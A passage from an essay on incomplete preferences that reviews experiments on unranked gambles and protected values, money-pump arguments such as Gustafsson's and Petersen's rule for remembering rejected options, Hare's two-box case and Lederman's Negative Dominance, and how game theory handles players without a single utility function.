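Participants also seemed to distinguish gaps in their preferences from indifference. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two equally and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. Participants tended to rank gambles equally when the payoffs were similar and to say "I don't know" when the payoffs were very different, which fits Raz's example of two very different careers.

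One gamble paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was. Another paid $14 and $2. If v is the chance of a verb, their average payoffs are

9 + 2v and 14 − 12v

These are equal when v is about 0.36. Someone who cares only about the average payoff, and thinks the chance is somewhere between 30 and 40 per cent, can't rank the gambles because her beliefs are imprecise. Someone else may be sure the chance is one in three. The second gamble then pays about 33 cents more on average, but she may not know whether that is worth the risk of getting only $2, because her tastes are imprecise.

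Tastes seem to explain most of the gaps. Among participants who were certain of the chance of a verb, 36 per cent still said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 43 per cent of those who were uncertain. When Nielsen and Rigotti told about 300 new participants the exact odds, 37 per cent said it at least once. These results support pjeby's case, because more information about the gambles would not fill these gaps.

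However, "I don't know how I rank" could mean that a person has no ranking, or that she has one and hasn't worked it out. In another experiment, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs or wrote them as complicated sums, and the share of people who said they didn't know at least once rose to 76 per cent. Some of those people would presumably have found a ranking if they had worked out the sums.

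Nielsen and Rigotti also think that people have gaps they are unaware of. The same participants had to choose between every pair of gambles in another part of the experiment, and 14 per cent of the preferences they had stated were reversed there. Almost everyone, 95 per cent, reversed at least one. That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Each participant stated a preference in about 45 comparisons, so if people slipped only 5 per cent of the time, nine in ten would still reverse at least one answer:

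1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90

Nielsen and Rigotti have a better argument, which is that people reversed their preferences most often on the questions where others said they didn't know. We would expect this if the reversals came from gaps, but people also make more mistakes on hard questions.

### Refusing to trade

Psychologists have studied trade-offs that many people refuse to make, which are closer than money gambles to the choices that worried pjeby. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who could pay for an operation to save a young boy or spend the money on other hospital needs. They called this a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even when he saved the boy. In a tragic trade-off, where he could save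 only one of two children, they thought better of him for deliberating.

In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied what they called protected values, which are values that resist trade-offs. People with such values said that certain acts, such as destroying a natural forest, were wrong however great the benefits. They often said that a small violation was as wrong as a large one. They also tended to care more about not taking part in the act themselves than about how often it happened.

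A refusal of this kind may reflect a complete ranking rather than a gap. Someone who would not allow a forest to be destroyed for any sum of money ranks keeping the forest above every sum. A person with a gap would not rank the forest above or below at least some sums, and couldn't say whether she should accept them. Both people might answer "I can't put a price on that", so a survey that records only the refusal can't be used to tell them apart.

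The refusal might instead express lexical priority, like that of the official who put lives before money. Baron and Sarah Leshner tested how firmly people held such views in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000). Many people became less absolute when asked to think of cases where the benefits might be large enough. People were also more willing to accept a trade-off when the harm was small or unlikely. Someone who gave the forest lexical priority over money would refuse to accept even a tiny chance of harming it for money. She would also care how much forest was lost, unlike many of Baron and Spranca's subjects.

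Tetlock's results suggest that people may refuse trade-offs partly as a social signal. If observers condemn an administrator just for thinking about the price of a child's life, he has good reason to say he would never consider it, whatever he would do in private. But a refusal can be sincere without reflecting a ranking of outcomes. Someone who says "I won't help cut down that forest" may be following a rule about her own conduct, as in Anderson's account of obligations.

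Baron and Leshner's questions may have revealed exchange rates that people already had and were hiding, or may equally have led people to form new ones. Either way, many refusals are less absolute than they sound, and a modeller who treated them all as infinite exchange rates would misrepresent the people who gave them. To show that a refusal reflects a gap, a researcher would have to offer improvements to each option and find a range over which the person still had no preference.

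### Petrol money

People sometimes treat even money as non-fungible. In *Fungibility and Consumer Choice* (2013), the economists Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro examined which grade of petrol American households bought as prices changed. If every grade rises by $1 a gallon, the price difference between premium and regular stays the same, but a household that buys 60 gallons a month has $60 less to spend on everything else. If the household treats money as fungible, it should react as it would to losing $60 a month for any other reason, by cutting back a little on many things.

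Hastings and Shapiro found that when petrol prices rose, households switched to cheaper grades far more than the loss of income could explain. A model in which people keep a separate mental budget for petrol fitted the purchases well. When that budget was tight, households seemed to care more about an extra dollar spent on petrol than an extra dollar spent on groceries.

This evidence supports pjeby's claim that people value things non-fungibly, but not his inference that their preferences form only a partial order. A household with a petrol budget may know exactly which grade it prefers at every price. An economist could represent its choices with a utility function that counts petrol spending separately from other spending, just as Leila's function counted her two children separately. The economist would be wrong to assume that a dollar has the same value to the household whatever it is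 spent on.

### From small sums to lives

Together, the experiments make it unlikely that everyone has complete preferences, even over simple bets and consumer goods, but they don't show that gaps are common. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people directly, most reported no gaps, and the rest could rank nearly every pair. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple experiments. A single utility function may therefore be a reasonable approximation for an economist predicting how people will choose between small gambles.

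Gaps may be more common when lives are at stake. Two money gambles can be compared in a common unit, so the only difficulty is how to weigh the risks, but there is no such unit for comparing a longer life with severe pain to a shorter one without it. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, people had more trouble ranking options that were very different or hard to understand, and medical treatments are often both.

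A patient, however, may spend weeks on a decision that matters to her, while the subjects in these experiments usually spent seconds. If thinking helps people complete their rankings, as it may have for those who had to choose headsets, some of her gaps would close before she had to decide. Perplexed similarly argued that people try hardest to be rational when a decision is important. Experiments with larger payoffs can partly test this claim.

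The laboratory subjects made no life-or-death decisions. Surveys about which patient should receive a kidney concern such decisions, but respondents don't bear the consequences of their answers. They are also judging what should happen to strangers, whereas someone choosing a gamble or a headset is choosing for herself. A person might know exactly what risks she would take with her own life but have no ranking of two strangers, or she might rank them by a rule she would never apply to herself.

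## Whether rational choice requires a complete ranking

Even if many people have gaps in their preferences, the gaps may be a fault, like the sunk-cost fallacy. The main argument that consistent choice requires a complete ranking is that a person with gaps can accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss.

### Losing a bonus in two trades

Nadia has an offer from a law firm that includes a $1,000 signing bonus. She prefers the law job with the bonus to the same job without it, but she doesn't rank either against a place in an orchestra. A recruiter offers her the orchestra place in exchange for the law firm's offer. She doesn't prefer the law job, so she accepts. He then offers her the law job without the bonus in exchange for the orchestra place. She doesn't prefer the orchestra place, so she accepts again and ends up with her original job minus $1,000.

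To conclude that Nadia's preferences are irrational, a defender of complete rankings has to assume several things:

- Nadia's gap survives a small loss, so she doesn't prefer the orchestra place even to the law job without the bonus.
- She may accept any option unless she prefers another one that is available.
- Only the options still open to her matter, so the bonus she gave up has no bearing on the second trade.
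- She takes each offer as it comes, without planning ahead.
- It is irrational to pay for something you could have kept for free.

If Nadia were merely indifferent between the orchestra place and the law job with the bonus, she would refuse the second trade. The assumption that she doesn't plan ahead weakens the argument, because anyone can lose out to a recruiter who knows more about what is coming.

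The stamp collector who paid to trade in a circle was also in a worse position than Nadia, because the collector preferred each new stamp to the one she had. Nadia could refuse either trade without acting against her preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a scheme like the recruiter's "non-forcing" and finds it an implausible way to exploit anyone. If Nadia keeps the orchestra place, the recruiter has only swapped one job for another.

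### Four offers she can foresee

Gustafsson therefore looks for a scheme that works on someone who knows every offer in advance. In the two-trade case, he thinks Nadia should refuse the orchestra place. Accepting it could leave her with the law job but no bonus, which is worse than what she has, and couldn't get her anything she prefers. His rule of caution, roughly, is to avoid any choice that might leave you worse off than the alternative and can't leave you better off.

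Caution protects her there, but leaves her worse off in a longer series of offers. Suppose the law firm's bonus is $2,000, and the recruiter will make up to four offers, stopping when she accepts one. If she refuses them all, she keeps the law job and its bonus.

| Offer | If she accepts | What refusing could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law, $1,000 | Law with no bonus, or orchestra with $1,000 |
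| 2 | Law, no bonus | Orchestra, $1,000 |
| 3 | Orchestra, $1,000 | Law with $2,000, or orchestra with no bonus |
| 4 | Orchestra, no bonus | Law, $2,000 |

Nadia works backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 she has no ranking of the two jobs, so she might take either. At offer 3, accepting would give her the orchestra place with $1,000. Refusing could leave her with the same place and no bonus, and couldn't get her anything she prefers, so she would accept. At offer 2, she would therefore be choosing between the law job with no bonus and the orchestra with $1,000, and might take either. At offer 1, accepting would give her the law job with $1,000. Refusing could leave her with the same job and no bonus, and again couldn't get her anything she prefers. So she accepts the first offer and loses $1,000, although she could have kept the full bonus by refusing every offer. Gustafsson adds that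 a longer series could cost her far more.

Nadia could refuse all four offers, but she expects to be free to accept the fourth, because by then only two unranked jobs will be left. The argument therefore relies heavily on the assumption that options she has turned down don't affect what she may choose. Gustafsson compares a rejected option to a sunk cost, since she can no longer get it. He acknowledges that his argument would fail if it could be irrational for her to abandon a tie-breaking rule she had adopted.

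He thinks it is enough for a person to be disposed to rank any two options if she were to compare them. She need not have compared every pair in advance, just as a calculator can work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum. This makes completeness a more reasonable demand than it may sound.

Even if Gustafsson is right, he has shown only that Nadia needs a complete ranking. Some complete rankings have no utility function, such as the ranking of the official who put the purity of water before its cost. To get expected utilities, a defender also needs the continuity axiom, and Gustafsson says the best argument he can find for it is only "almost a money-pump argument".

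### Remembering what she turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has suggested a rule against choosing any option that you consider worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, once Nadia has given up the law job with its $1,000 bonus, she may keep the orchestra place but may not take the law job without the bonus, which would leave her $1,000 worse off than if she had kept the first offer.

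The rule also protects her in the series of four offers. By offer 4, she has turned down the orchestra place with $1,000, so she can't take that place without a bonus, and she keeps the law job with $2,000. By offer 2, she has turned down the law job with $1,000, so she can't take that job without a bonus. She can therefore see at the start that refusing leads either to the law job with $2,000 or to the orchestra place with $1,000. Neither is worse than the law job with $1,000, so she no longer has a reason to pay.

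Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a formal version. His agent rules out any available plan that is worse than another, or worse than one that was available earlier, and may follow any plan that remains. Petersen proves that if this agent knows the whole series of choices, it never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have had. When chance events intervene, he can guarantee only that the agent's plan was no worse than another, since a good plan may turn out badly. He also shows that, for agents with gaps in their preferences, working backwards from the last choice is not always enough unless they also rule out plans worse than those available earlier.

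Gustafsson would object that Nadia is honouring a sunk cost. But people who commit the sunk-cost fallacy usually act against their preferences among the options they still have, as when someone sits through a film she would rather leave. Nadia has no preference between the two remaining jobs, and uses the job she turned down only to decide between them. That seems harmless, and it saves her $1,000. It does require remembering rejected options, which may be a problem for an organisation whose staff don't know what their predecessors turned down.

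pjeby's view that people think consciously about conflicts suggests another reply. Nadia could settle her ranking when the recruiter makes his first offer. If she decides that she prefers the orchestra, she won't swap back, and if she decides that she prefers the law job, she won't swap at all. This works only if she sticks to her decision. If she settled the question afresh each morning, she could still choose the orchestra on Monday and the law job without the bonus on Tuesday.

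Anyone who gives this reply also concedes a good deal to Gustafsson. If Nadia would reach the same ranking whenever she compared the two jobs, her preferences were complete all along by his definition. pjeby could answer that her decision depends on when and how the recruiter asks, so she isn't disposed to reach any particular ranking.

### Whether her ranking becomes complete

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once argued that there was nothing wrong with an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades one for the other. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) retract this in *Why Not Subagents?*. They claim that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse by the agent's own preferences than another it could have followed.

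An agent that refuses every trade except a clear improvement can't end up worse off, but it can miss a gain. Suppose it prefers pepperoni to mushroom and can't rank anchovy against either. It has mushroom, which it could trade for anchovy and then for pepperoni. If it refuses the first trade, it is left with mushroom. However, an agent with a complete ranking that put anchovy last would also refuse the first trade if it considered each offer separately. Either agent could get the pepperoni by planning ahead.

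Planning is harder if the agent doesn't know which trades it will get. If it has only a 50% chance of being able to trade anchovy for pepperoni, then trading mushroom for anchovy is a gamble with an even chance of ending up with pepperoni or anchovy. The agent may not rank that gamble against keeping mushroom, in which case its preferences permit either choice.

In the comments on Petersen's article, Wentworth raised the further worry that an agent following Petersen's rule may end up behaving as if its ranking were complete. In his view, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan.

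Petersen replies that choosing an option is different from ranking it higher. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. If it faced the same choice again, it might choose the water.

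Under the rule, once Nadia has turned down the law job with $1,000 for the orchestra, she will never take the law job without a bonus, just as if she preferred the orchestra. But if the law firm came back with $1,500, she could either accept or stay in the orchestra. Someone who ranked the orchestra equal to the law job with $1,000 would have to accept. So although some complete ranking will fit whatever Nadia does, it would misdescribe what her preferences permit.

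Some gaps do close when unforeseen options appear, because the agent may then have to avoid a new option that is worse than one it gave up. Petersen shows a limit to this. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent ranks each option against everything in its own group and nothing outside it. However many choices the agent faces, it remains free to choose between the best options of the different groups.

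Wentworth and Petersen partly answer different questions. An observer predicting what Nadia will do after she has settled on a plan can use a complete ranking. An adviser deciding whether to consult her beforehand needs to know that she could accept either job. pjeby's complaint about lost information concerns the adviser, and Petersen's answer seems sufficient on that point.

### Choosing when nothing is best

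Thornley and Petersen both build on a simpler rule, which Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule. Under this rule, you may choose an option if you prefer no other available option to it. Maria may therefore choose the front-row seat or dinner with her brother, but not the back row. A stricter rule would require her to choose an option at least as good as every other, but she has none, because neither the front row nor the dinner is at least as good as the other. When someone has a complete and transitive ranking of a finite number of options, both rules permit the same choices, so economists who assume completeness need not distinguish them.

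Some philosophers think a choice must do more than satisfy the Maximization Rule to be justified. If what Maria ought to choose depends on how her options compare, and two of them can't be compared, it may seem that nothing could justify choosing either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one attraction of a fourth relation such as parity is that it would give her a positive comparison to rely on.

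Nien-hê Hsieh has argued that people can justifiably choose between incomparable options even if comparisons determine what they ought to choose. If he is right, Maria doesn't need a complete ranking. For example, she could defend choosing the dinner by saying that no other option was better, which is a fact about how her options compare. She couldn't defend the back row this way, because a better option was available.

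This justification is limited. If a friend asks why she didn't go to the concert, Maria can give reasons for the dinner, but she can't say they outweighed the reasons for the concert. But the same is true of anyone who picks one of two equally good options, and we don't call that choice irrational.

### A dollar in one of two boxes

The philosopher Caspar Hare devised a case in which gaps in a ranking cause a problem even in a single choice. Suppose that Ines can't rank her grandfather's letters against a fine violin, and that adding a dollar to either would still leave her unable to rank them. Her uncle tosses a coin to decide which goes in which box, and doesn't show her the result. He then adds a dollar to the left box and lets her choose one.

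| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Letters and $1 | Violin and $1 |
| Right box | Violin | Letters |

The case for taking the left box is strong, because both boxes give her an even chance of the letters or the violin, but only the left box adds a dollar to whichever she gets. This reasoning uses stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if, for every outcome x, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as x, and for some x it gives a higher chance. Both boxes give an even chance of something at least as good as the letters alone, and the same is true of the violin alone. But only the left box gives any chance of something at least as good as the letters with a dollar.

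There is also a case for having no preference. If the coin landed heads, the left box contains the letters and a dollar, which Ines doesn't prefer to the violin. If it landed tails, the left box contains the violin and a dollar, which she doesn't prefer to the letters. So she knows that if she looked inside both boxes, she would not prefer the left one, whatever she saw. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, trace this reasoning to a principle that Hare called Recognition. Its key idea, as they state it, is that one gamble is not better than another if, in every possible state of the world, its prize is not at least as good as the other's.

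Someone with a complete ranking can't face this conflict. If she doesn't prefer the letters and a dollar to the violin, she must like the violin at least as much, and so prefer it to the letters alone. She would then prefer the left box if the coin landed tails.

According to Tarsney and colleagues, Hare, Bader and Rabinowicz reject the principle that would stop Ines from preferring the left box, while several other philosophers accept it. Taking the dollar seems right. While the boxes are closed, the letters and the violin are equally likely to be in either, so the dollar is the only difference Ines can act on. If she looked inside, she would face a different problem, because she would have to compare the letters with the violin. Still, it is odd for her to prefer the left box when she knows she would lose that preference if she learned more, since we normally expect people to defer to their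 better-informed selves.

### Apples, oranges and independence

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes a weaker principle, which he calls Negative Dominance. It requires that a person prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Ines satisfies it when she takes the left box, because she prefers the letters with a dollar to the letters without. Lederman shows that, for many people with gaps in their preferences, even this principle conflicts with the independence axiom.

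Lederman's proof uses the example of a shopper who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. She can't rank gaining four apples and losing two oranges, written (4, −2), against keeping what she has, written (0, 0). She also can't rank losing two apples and gaining four oranges, written (−2, 4), against (0, 0). Suppose that when only one kind of fruit is involved, she cares only about the average, so an even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good to her as (0, 0).

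1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is as good as (0, 0), and so is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4). By independence, a lottery that gives each of these four outcomes a one-in-four chance is also as good as (0, 0).
2. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), which adds four oranges, and replace (0, −4) with (4, −4), which adds four apples. Both changes are improvements, so by independence the new lottery is better than (0, 0).
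3. The possible outcomes are now (4, 0), (4, −4), (0, 4) and (−4, 4). The two with four extra apples average (4, −2), and the two with four extra oranges average (−2, 4). By independence, the lottery is therefore as good as a coin toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4).

So the shopper prefers the coin toss to keeping what she has, although she prefers neither of its possible results. That violates Negative Dominance.

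The proof doesn't depend on these particular numbers or on the shopper being neutral about risk, since Lederman also proves versions for people who dislike risk. But it does require that she be unable to rank at least one trade that gains her apples and at least one that gains her oranges, even though she would prefer a mixture of the two, such as one more of each fruit.

The sets of utility functions that Dubra and colleagues use satisfy independence, so they can violate Negative Dominance. Suppose two functions represent the shopper's preferences, where x is the change in apples and y the change in oranges:

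| | (4, −2) | (−2, 4) | Coin toss | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ = 3x + y | 10 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| u₂ = x + 3y | −2 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The functions disagree about each trade, but both rank the coin toss above keeping the fruit she has. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the functions represent. If one of them gives her true exchange rate and she doesn't know which, the coin toss is better either way and she should take it. The same is true if it is vague which function is correct. Tarsney and colleagues think giving up Negative Dominance is especially natural for someone who explains gaps in a ranking as indeterminacy between complete rankings.

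If she really has no exchange rate between apples and oranges, her preference for the coin toss is harder to defend. Whichever way the coin lands, she will come home with fruit that she doesn't prefer to what she had, and she won't get the average of one more apple and one more orange. Lederman therefore explores a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence, and he proves it consistent. But Gustafsson offers a money-pump argument against people who violate independence.

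### Two lives and one coin

Negative Dominance can also conflict with people's interests. Tarsney and colleagues suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that a slightly better artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. A coin toss will decide the lives of two people, Pat and Quinn, under one of two policies:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | Pat is an artist, Quinn a banker | Pat is a banker, Quinn an artist |
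| Policy 2 | Both are slightly better-off artists | Both are bankers |

Policy 2 gives each of them better prospects than Policy 1, because their chances of a banker's life and an artist's life are the same but the artist's life is better. But neither possible outcome of Policy 2 seems better than either outcome of Policy 1. If the coin lands heads, for instance, Policy 2 gives Quinn an artist's life instead of a banker's, and those lives are incomparable. Negative Dominance then implies that Policy 2 is not better than Policy 1.

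Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument against incomparability. Anyone who accepts that some lives are incomparable has to give up either Negative Dominance or the principle that a policy is better if it gives everyone better prospects. A utilitarian who ranks outcomes by total well-being can keep both in cases like this one.

They also give reasons for caution. It would be strange if principles about gambles could settle how an artist's life compares with a banker's. The two principles also conflict even when the ranking has no gaps, if there is no limit to the number of people who might exist. Suppose groups of people are created one after another, starting with a single person and doubling in size each time, with a one-in-three chance of stopping after each group. The final group have bad lives worth −1, and everyone else has a good life worth 1. Anyone who exists has a two-in-three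 chance of a good life, but the final group always outnumbers all the others combined by one, so the total is certain to be −1. If we swap the good and bad lives, everyone's prospects are worse, but the total is certain to be 1. Someone with a complete ranking must therefore also give up one of the principles, so the conflict over Pat and Quinn is weaker evidence against incomparability than it first appears.

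### The price of gaps and the price of closing them

A person who keeps gaps in her ranking can avoid certain losses, but she has to plan ahead or remember what she turned down, so she can't always judge a choice by the options in front of her. Under risk, she also has to give up some principle that looks obvious. Ines must either ignore a free reason to prefer one box or disagree with her better-informed self, and the shopper must give up independence or Negative Dominance. In these examples, someone with a complete ranking can keep all these principles.

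Requiring completeness forces people to make comparisons for which they have no basis. To complete her ranking, Nadia might decide that the orchestra place is exactly as good as the law job with a $1,200 bonus. She would then have to choose the orchestra if the bonus were $1,199 and the law firm if it were $1,201, though she can't say why the line should fall there. A figure of $5,000 would protect her from the recruiter equally well. The money pump therefore gives her a reason to adopt some figure as a policy, but no reason to think that the figure matches her preferences.

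The strength of that reason depends on the choices she will face. Gustafsson holds that her chance of meeting such a recruiter is irrelevant, because being rational should not depend on luck, but that chance matters to someone deciding whether the figure is worth adopting. Nadia may change jobs a few times and can probably remember what she turned down. An agency that makes thousands of related decisions through different offices has more to gain from a fixed figure, because no single official will remember them all.

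## Game theory when players lack a single utility

Nadia could plan ahead because the recruiter had fixed his four offers in advance, so she only had to predict her own later choices. In a game, the other players are choosing too, and each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Game theorists usually predict those choices with the economic-games assumption, which Perplexed defended and pjeby thought fit only for toy problems.

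### What the assumption contains

The assumption is that every player has a complete ranking of the possible outcomes and of lotteries over them, and acts to maximise the expected utility that represents it. This is also common knowledge, meaning that the players know it about one another, know that the others know it, and so on. Basu and Pattanaik (2014), in *Nash Equilibria of Games When Players' Preferences Are Quasi-Transitive*, note that much of game theory starts by giving each player a real-valued utility function. Some results depend on this more than others.

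A best reply is a strategy that serves a player at least as well as any other, given what the other players are doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the rest, so nobody gains by being the only one to change. If nobody randomises, a theorist can check for an equilibrium using only the players' rankings of the outcomes.

Mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with set probabilities, require more information about players' preferences. Suppose a tram passenger can buy a £3 ticket or travel without one and risk a £60 fine. She would always buy a ticket if inspectors checked every tram, making the checks a waste of money, and would never buy one if they never checked. In equilibrium, the company checks at random, just often enough to leave her indifferent between buying a ticket and risking the fine. If she cares only about money, the chance of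 a check, q, must satisfy 60q = 3, so the company checks one journey in 20. If the embarrassment of a fine is as bad for her as losing another £40, then 100q = 3, and the company needs to check only 3 per cent of journeys. The company therefore has to know her exchange rate between embarrassment and money to set its strategy.

Bargaining theory also uses the exact utility numbers. John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should pick the agreement that maximizes the product of their utility gains over what each would get if talks failed. Suppose two people can split £100 if they agree and get nothing otherwise. If utility equals money for both, they get £50 each. If one of them dislikes risk and her utility is the square root of the money, she gets about £33 and the other gets about £67. Doubling all of her utilities would not change the split. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect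 of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, describe this property, called scale invariance, as a frequent axiom in this kind of theory. But the split depends on how she ranks gambles, and Nash's method needs a complete ranking of them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded game theory, had doubts about completeness, and Aumann later called it perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. One commenter in the exchange with pjeby thought theorists assume a single utility because it is convenient. Perplexed gave a better reason, that people work extra hard to be rational about the decisions that really matter.

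### Larger stakes and better reasoning

According to Karagözoğlu and Urhan, the economists Vernon Smith and James Walker made a similar claim in 1993. They argued that because thinking takes effort, people will think harder when more is at stake, and their choices will come closer to what theorists predict. Smith and Walker reviewed 31 experiments and found this pattern, and people's behaviour also varied less as payments rose.

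In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested the idea with much larger payments than experimenters normally offer. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi questions that people often get wrong. At random, they offered some students 130 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30, for a correct answer and others 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income.

In one question, students had to give the chance that a woman with a positive screening test has breast cancer. One per cent of the women screened have cancer, and the test is positive for 80 per cent of those with it and 9.6 per cent of those without it. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 would have cancer and test positive, and about 95 would test positive without having cancer, so the chance is just under 8 per cent. Most people guess far too high because they pay too little attention to how rare the disease is.

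Students who could win the larger bonus tried harder, spending about 40 per cent longer on each question, but their answers hardly improved. On questions worded like the one about cancer, only about one answer in ten was roughly right with either bonus. The only clear gain was on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, where correct answers rose from 38 to 48 per cent. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. Enke and colleagues suggest that the larger bonus led students to rely less on their first thought, but that harder problems required a way of looking at the question that effort alone did not supply. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across the tasks.

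Perplexed could reply that the students had about an hour, while a family choosing an operation may have weeks and a company bidding for a licence can hire advisers. Enke and colleagues also note that larger payments often bring people closer to equilibrium in experimental games. So high stakes may improve decisions where people have time to learn or can buy expertise. It is less plausible that high stakes help just by making people try harder.

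Enke and colleagues also limited what any result could show by choosing tasks with an objectively correct answer and avoiding ones that depend on preferences. A student who got every question right might still have no ranking between a career in law and one in music. Better reasoning would help her judge probabilities, but it wouldn't necessarily give her an exchange rate between pay and fulfilment. Even if she had one, the other players would still have to find out what it was.

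### Refusing an unfair offer

Experiments on bargaining depend more directly on what people want. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) explain in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* that if both players care only about money, the proposer gets almost all of it in the standard equilibrium, because the responder prefers a little to nothing.

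People don't play this way. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) reports that proposers in industrialised societies offer 40 to 50 per cent on average, and that responders tend to see offers below 20 to 30 per cent as unfair and refuse them. Most of these experiments used small sums, so a defender of the theory could say that responders refused because they had little money to lose.

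Andersen and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in villages in north-east India with stakes of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, worth between 1.6 and 1,600 hours of work. They worded the instructions to encourage low offers so that they could see how often responders refused them. Responders were less likely to refuse an offer of the same percentage when the stakes were high. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary, reports that responders refused more than a quarter of offers at 2,000 rupees, about a month's income. At 20,000 rupees they refused one offer in 24, even though proposers offered a smaller share. If the true refusal rate had still been a quarter, the chance of a result that low would have been less than 1%.

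In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, Lisa Cameron reports an experiment in Indonesia with stakes of up to three months' spending. At higher stakes, responders were more willing to accept a given percentage, but proposers offered much the same share. Larney and colleagues pooled 31 studies of ultimatum and related games and found almost no effect of stakes on ultimatum offers. Karagözoğlu and Urhan suggest that two effects may oppose each other, since higher stakes increase both the money a proposer gives up by making a fair offer and the money they lose if the responder refuses.

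Responders in India refused less often, and so came closer to the textbook prediction, when a year's income was at stake. A simpler explanation than Perplexed is that they cared about both money and fairness, and the experimenters had increased only the money. Responders had nothing difficult to work out at any stake. Suppose a responder would give up 500 rupees to avoid accepting an insulting offer, and the proposer always offers her a tenth of the stake. She refuses 2, 20 and 200 rupees, and accepts 2,000. She has a single utility throughout and reasons equally well each time. Matthew Rabin proposed a model of this kind in 1993, in which the value of fairness has an upper limit and the value of money does not.

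Her refusals are therefore evidence against the assumption that players care only about money, but they are consistent with each player having a single utility. Her acceptance at the top stake is not evidence for a single utility, because someone who could only value the insult at somewhere between 100 and 1,000 rupees would also accept 2,000. The offer of 200 is the only one that such a person could not rank against refusing.

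This matters for pjeby's argument because his cases differ from the experiment. A bigger dam could produce more electricity, but a flood could also kill more people. Larger stakes make choices easier if only one of the goods grows, but if both grow, a person who couldn't rank a small risk to life against a small saving may be no better able to rank a large risk against a large saving.

### Equilibrium without completeness

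Perplexed also objected that economists were less naive about partial orders than pjeby supposed. Economists routinely use Pareto's rule, which is a partial order. They have also shown that much of game theory still holds when players leave some outcomes unranked.

Equilibrium is usually defined as each player making a best reply, a strategy at least as good as every alternative. A player whose preferences have gaps may have no such strategy. Theorists can instead require that no player prefer any available alternative to her own strategy, which applies the Maximization Rule to all the players at once.

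In 1959, Lloyd Shapley studied games whose payoffs are lists of numbers. For instance, a general choosing where to send troops might care about both ground held and casualties but have no exchange rate between them. Shapley showed how to find the equilibria by weighting the entries in each list and solving the ordinary games that result.

According to *A Core Existence Theorem for Games Without Ordered Preferences*, Wayne Shafer and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1975 that Nash equilibria exist in games where preferences may be neither complete nor transitive, and so did David Gale and Andreu Mas-Colell. Roughly, Shafer and Sonnenschein required that a player's preferences not change abruptly when the strategies change slightly, and that no strategy be a mixture of others she prefers to it. In their model, a player's options may depend on what others do, just as what a shopper can afford depends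 on prices, so the result covers markets as well as games.

For example, a baker may think a fish is worth between two and four loaves, while a fisherman thinks it is worth between one and three. If the baker valued the fish at exactly three loaves and the fisherman valued it at exactly two, both would gain by trading at any price in between. But with only these ranges, at a price of two and a half loaves, the baker can't rank buying against not buying, and the fisherman can't rank selling against not selling. They may trade or not, and neither will prefer to have done otherwise. Both outcomes are equilibria, so even someone who knew their preferences perfectly couldn't predict whether they will trade.

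Theories about groups that can make binding agreements depend more on utility. Their central idea is the core, the set of outcomes that no group of players could improve on by acting together. *A Core Existence Theorem for Games Without Ordered Preferences* points out that the usual definition describes outcomes as lists of utilities, so it needs a utility for every player. To avoid using utilities, theorists have to define the core by what each member of a group prefers.

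Extending results by Shapley and Aumann, Bade (2005) proved in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* that, when concave functions represent the players' preferences, the equilibria of a game with incomplete preferences are exactly the equilibria, taken together, of all the games obtained by completing those preferences with weights. A function is concave if a mixture of two options scores at least as high as the average of their separate scores.

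The example of the nurse with a scarce painkiller shows why this condition matters. Neither lopsided plan was better than her even plan for both patients, so a partial order allows the even plan, but no set of weights would lead her to choose it. If she could toss a coin between the lopsided plans and cared only about average hours, the toss would beat the even plan, and every option the partial order still allowed could be found using some set of weights.

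### A theatre and its landlord

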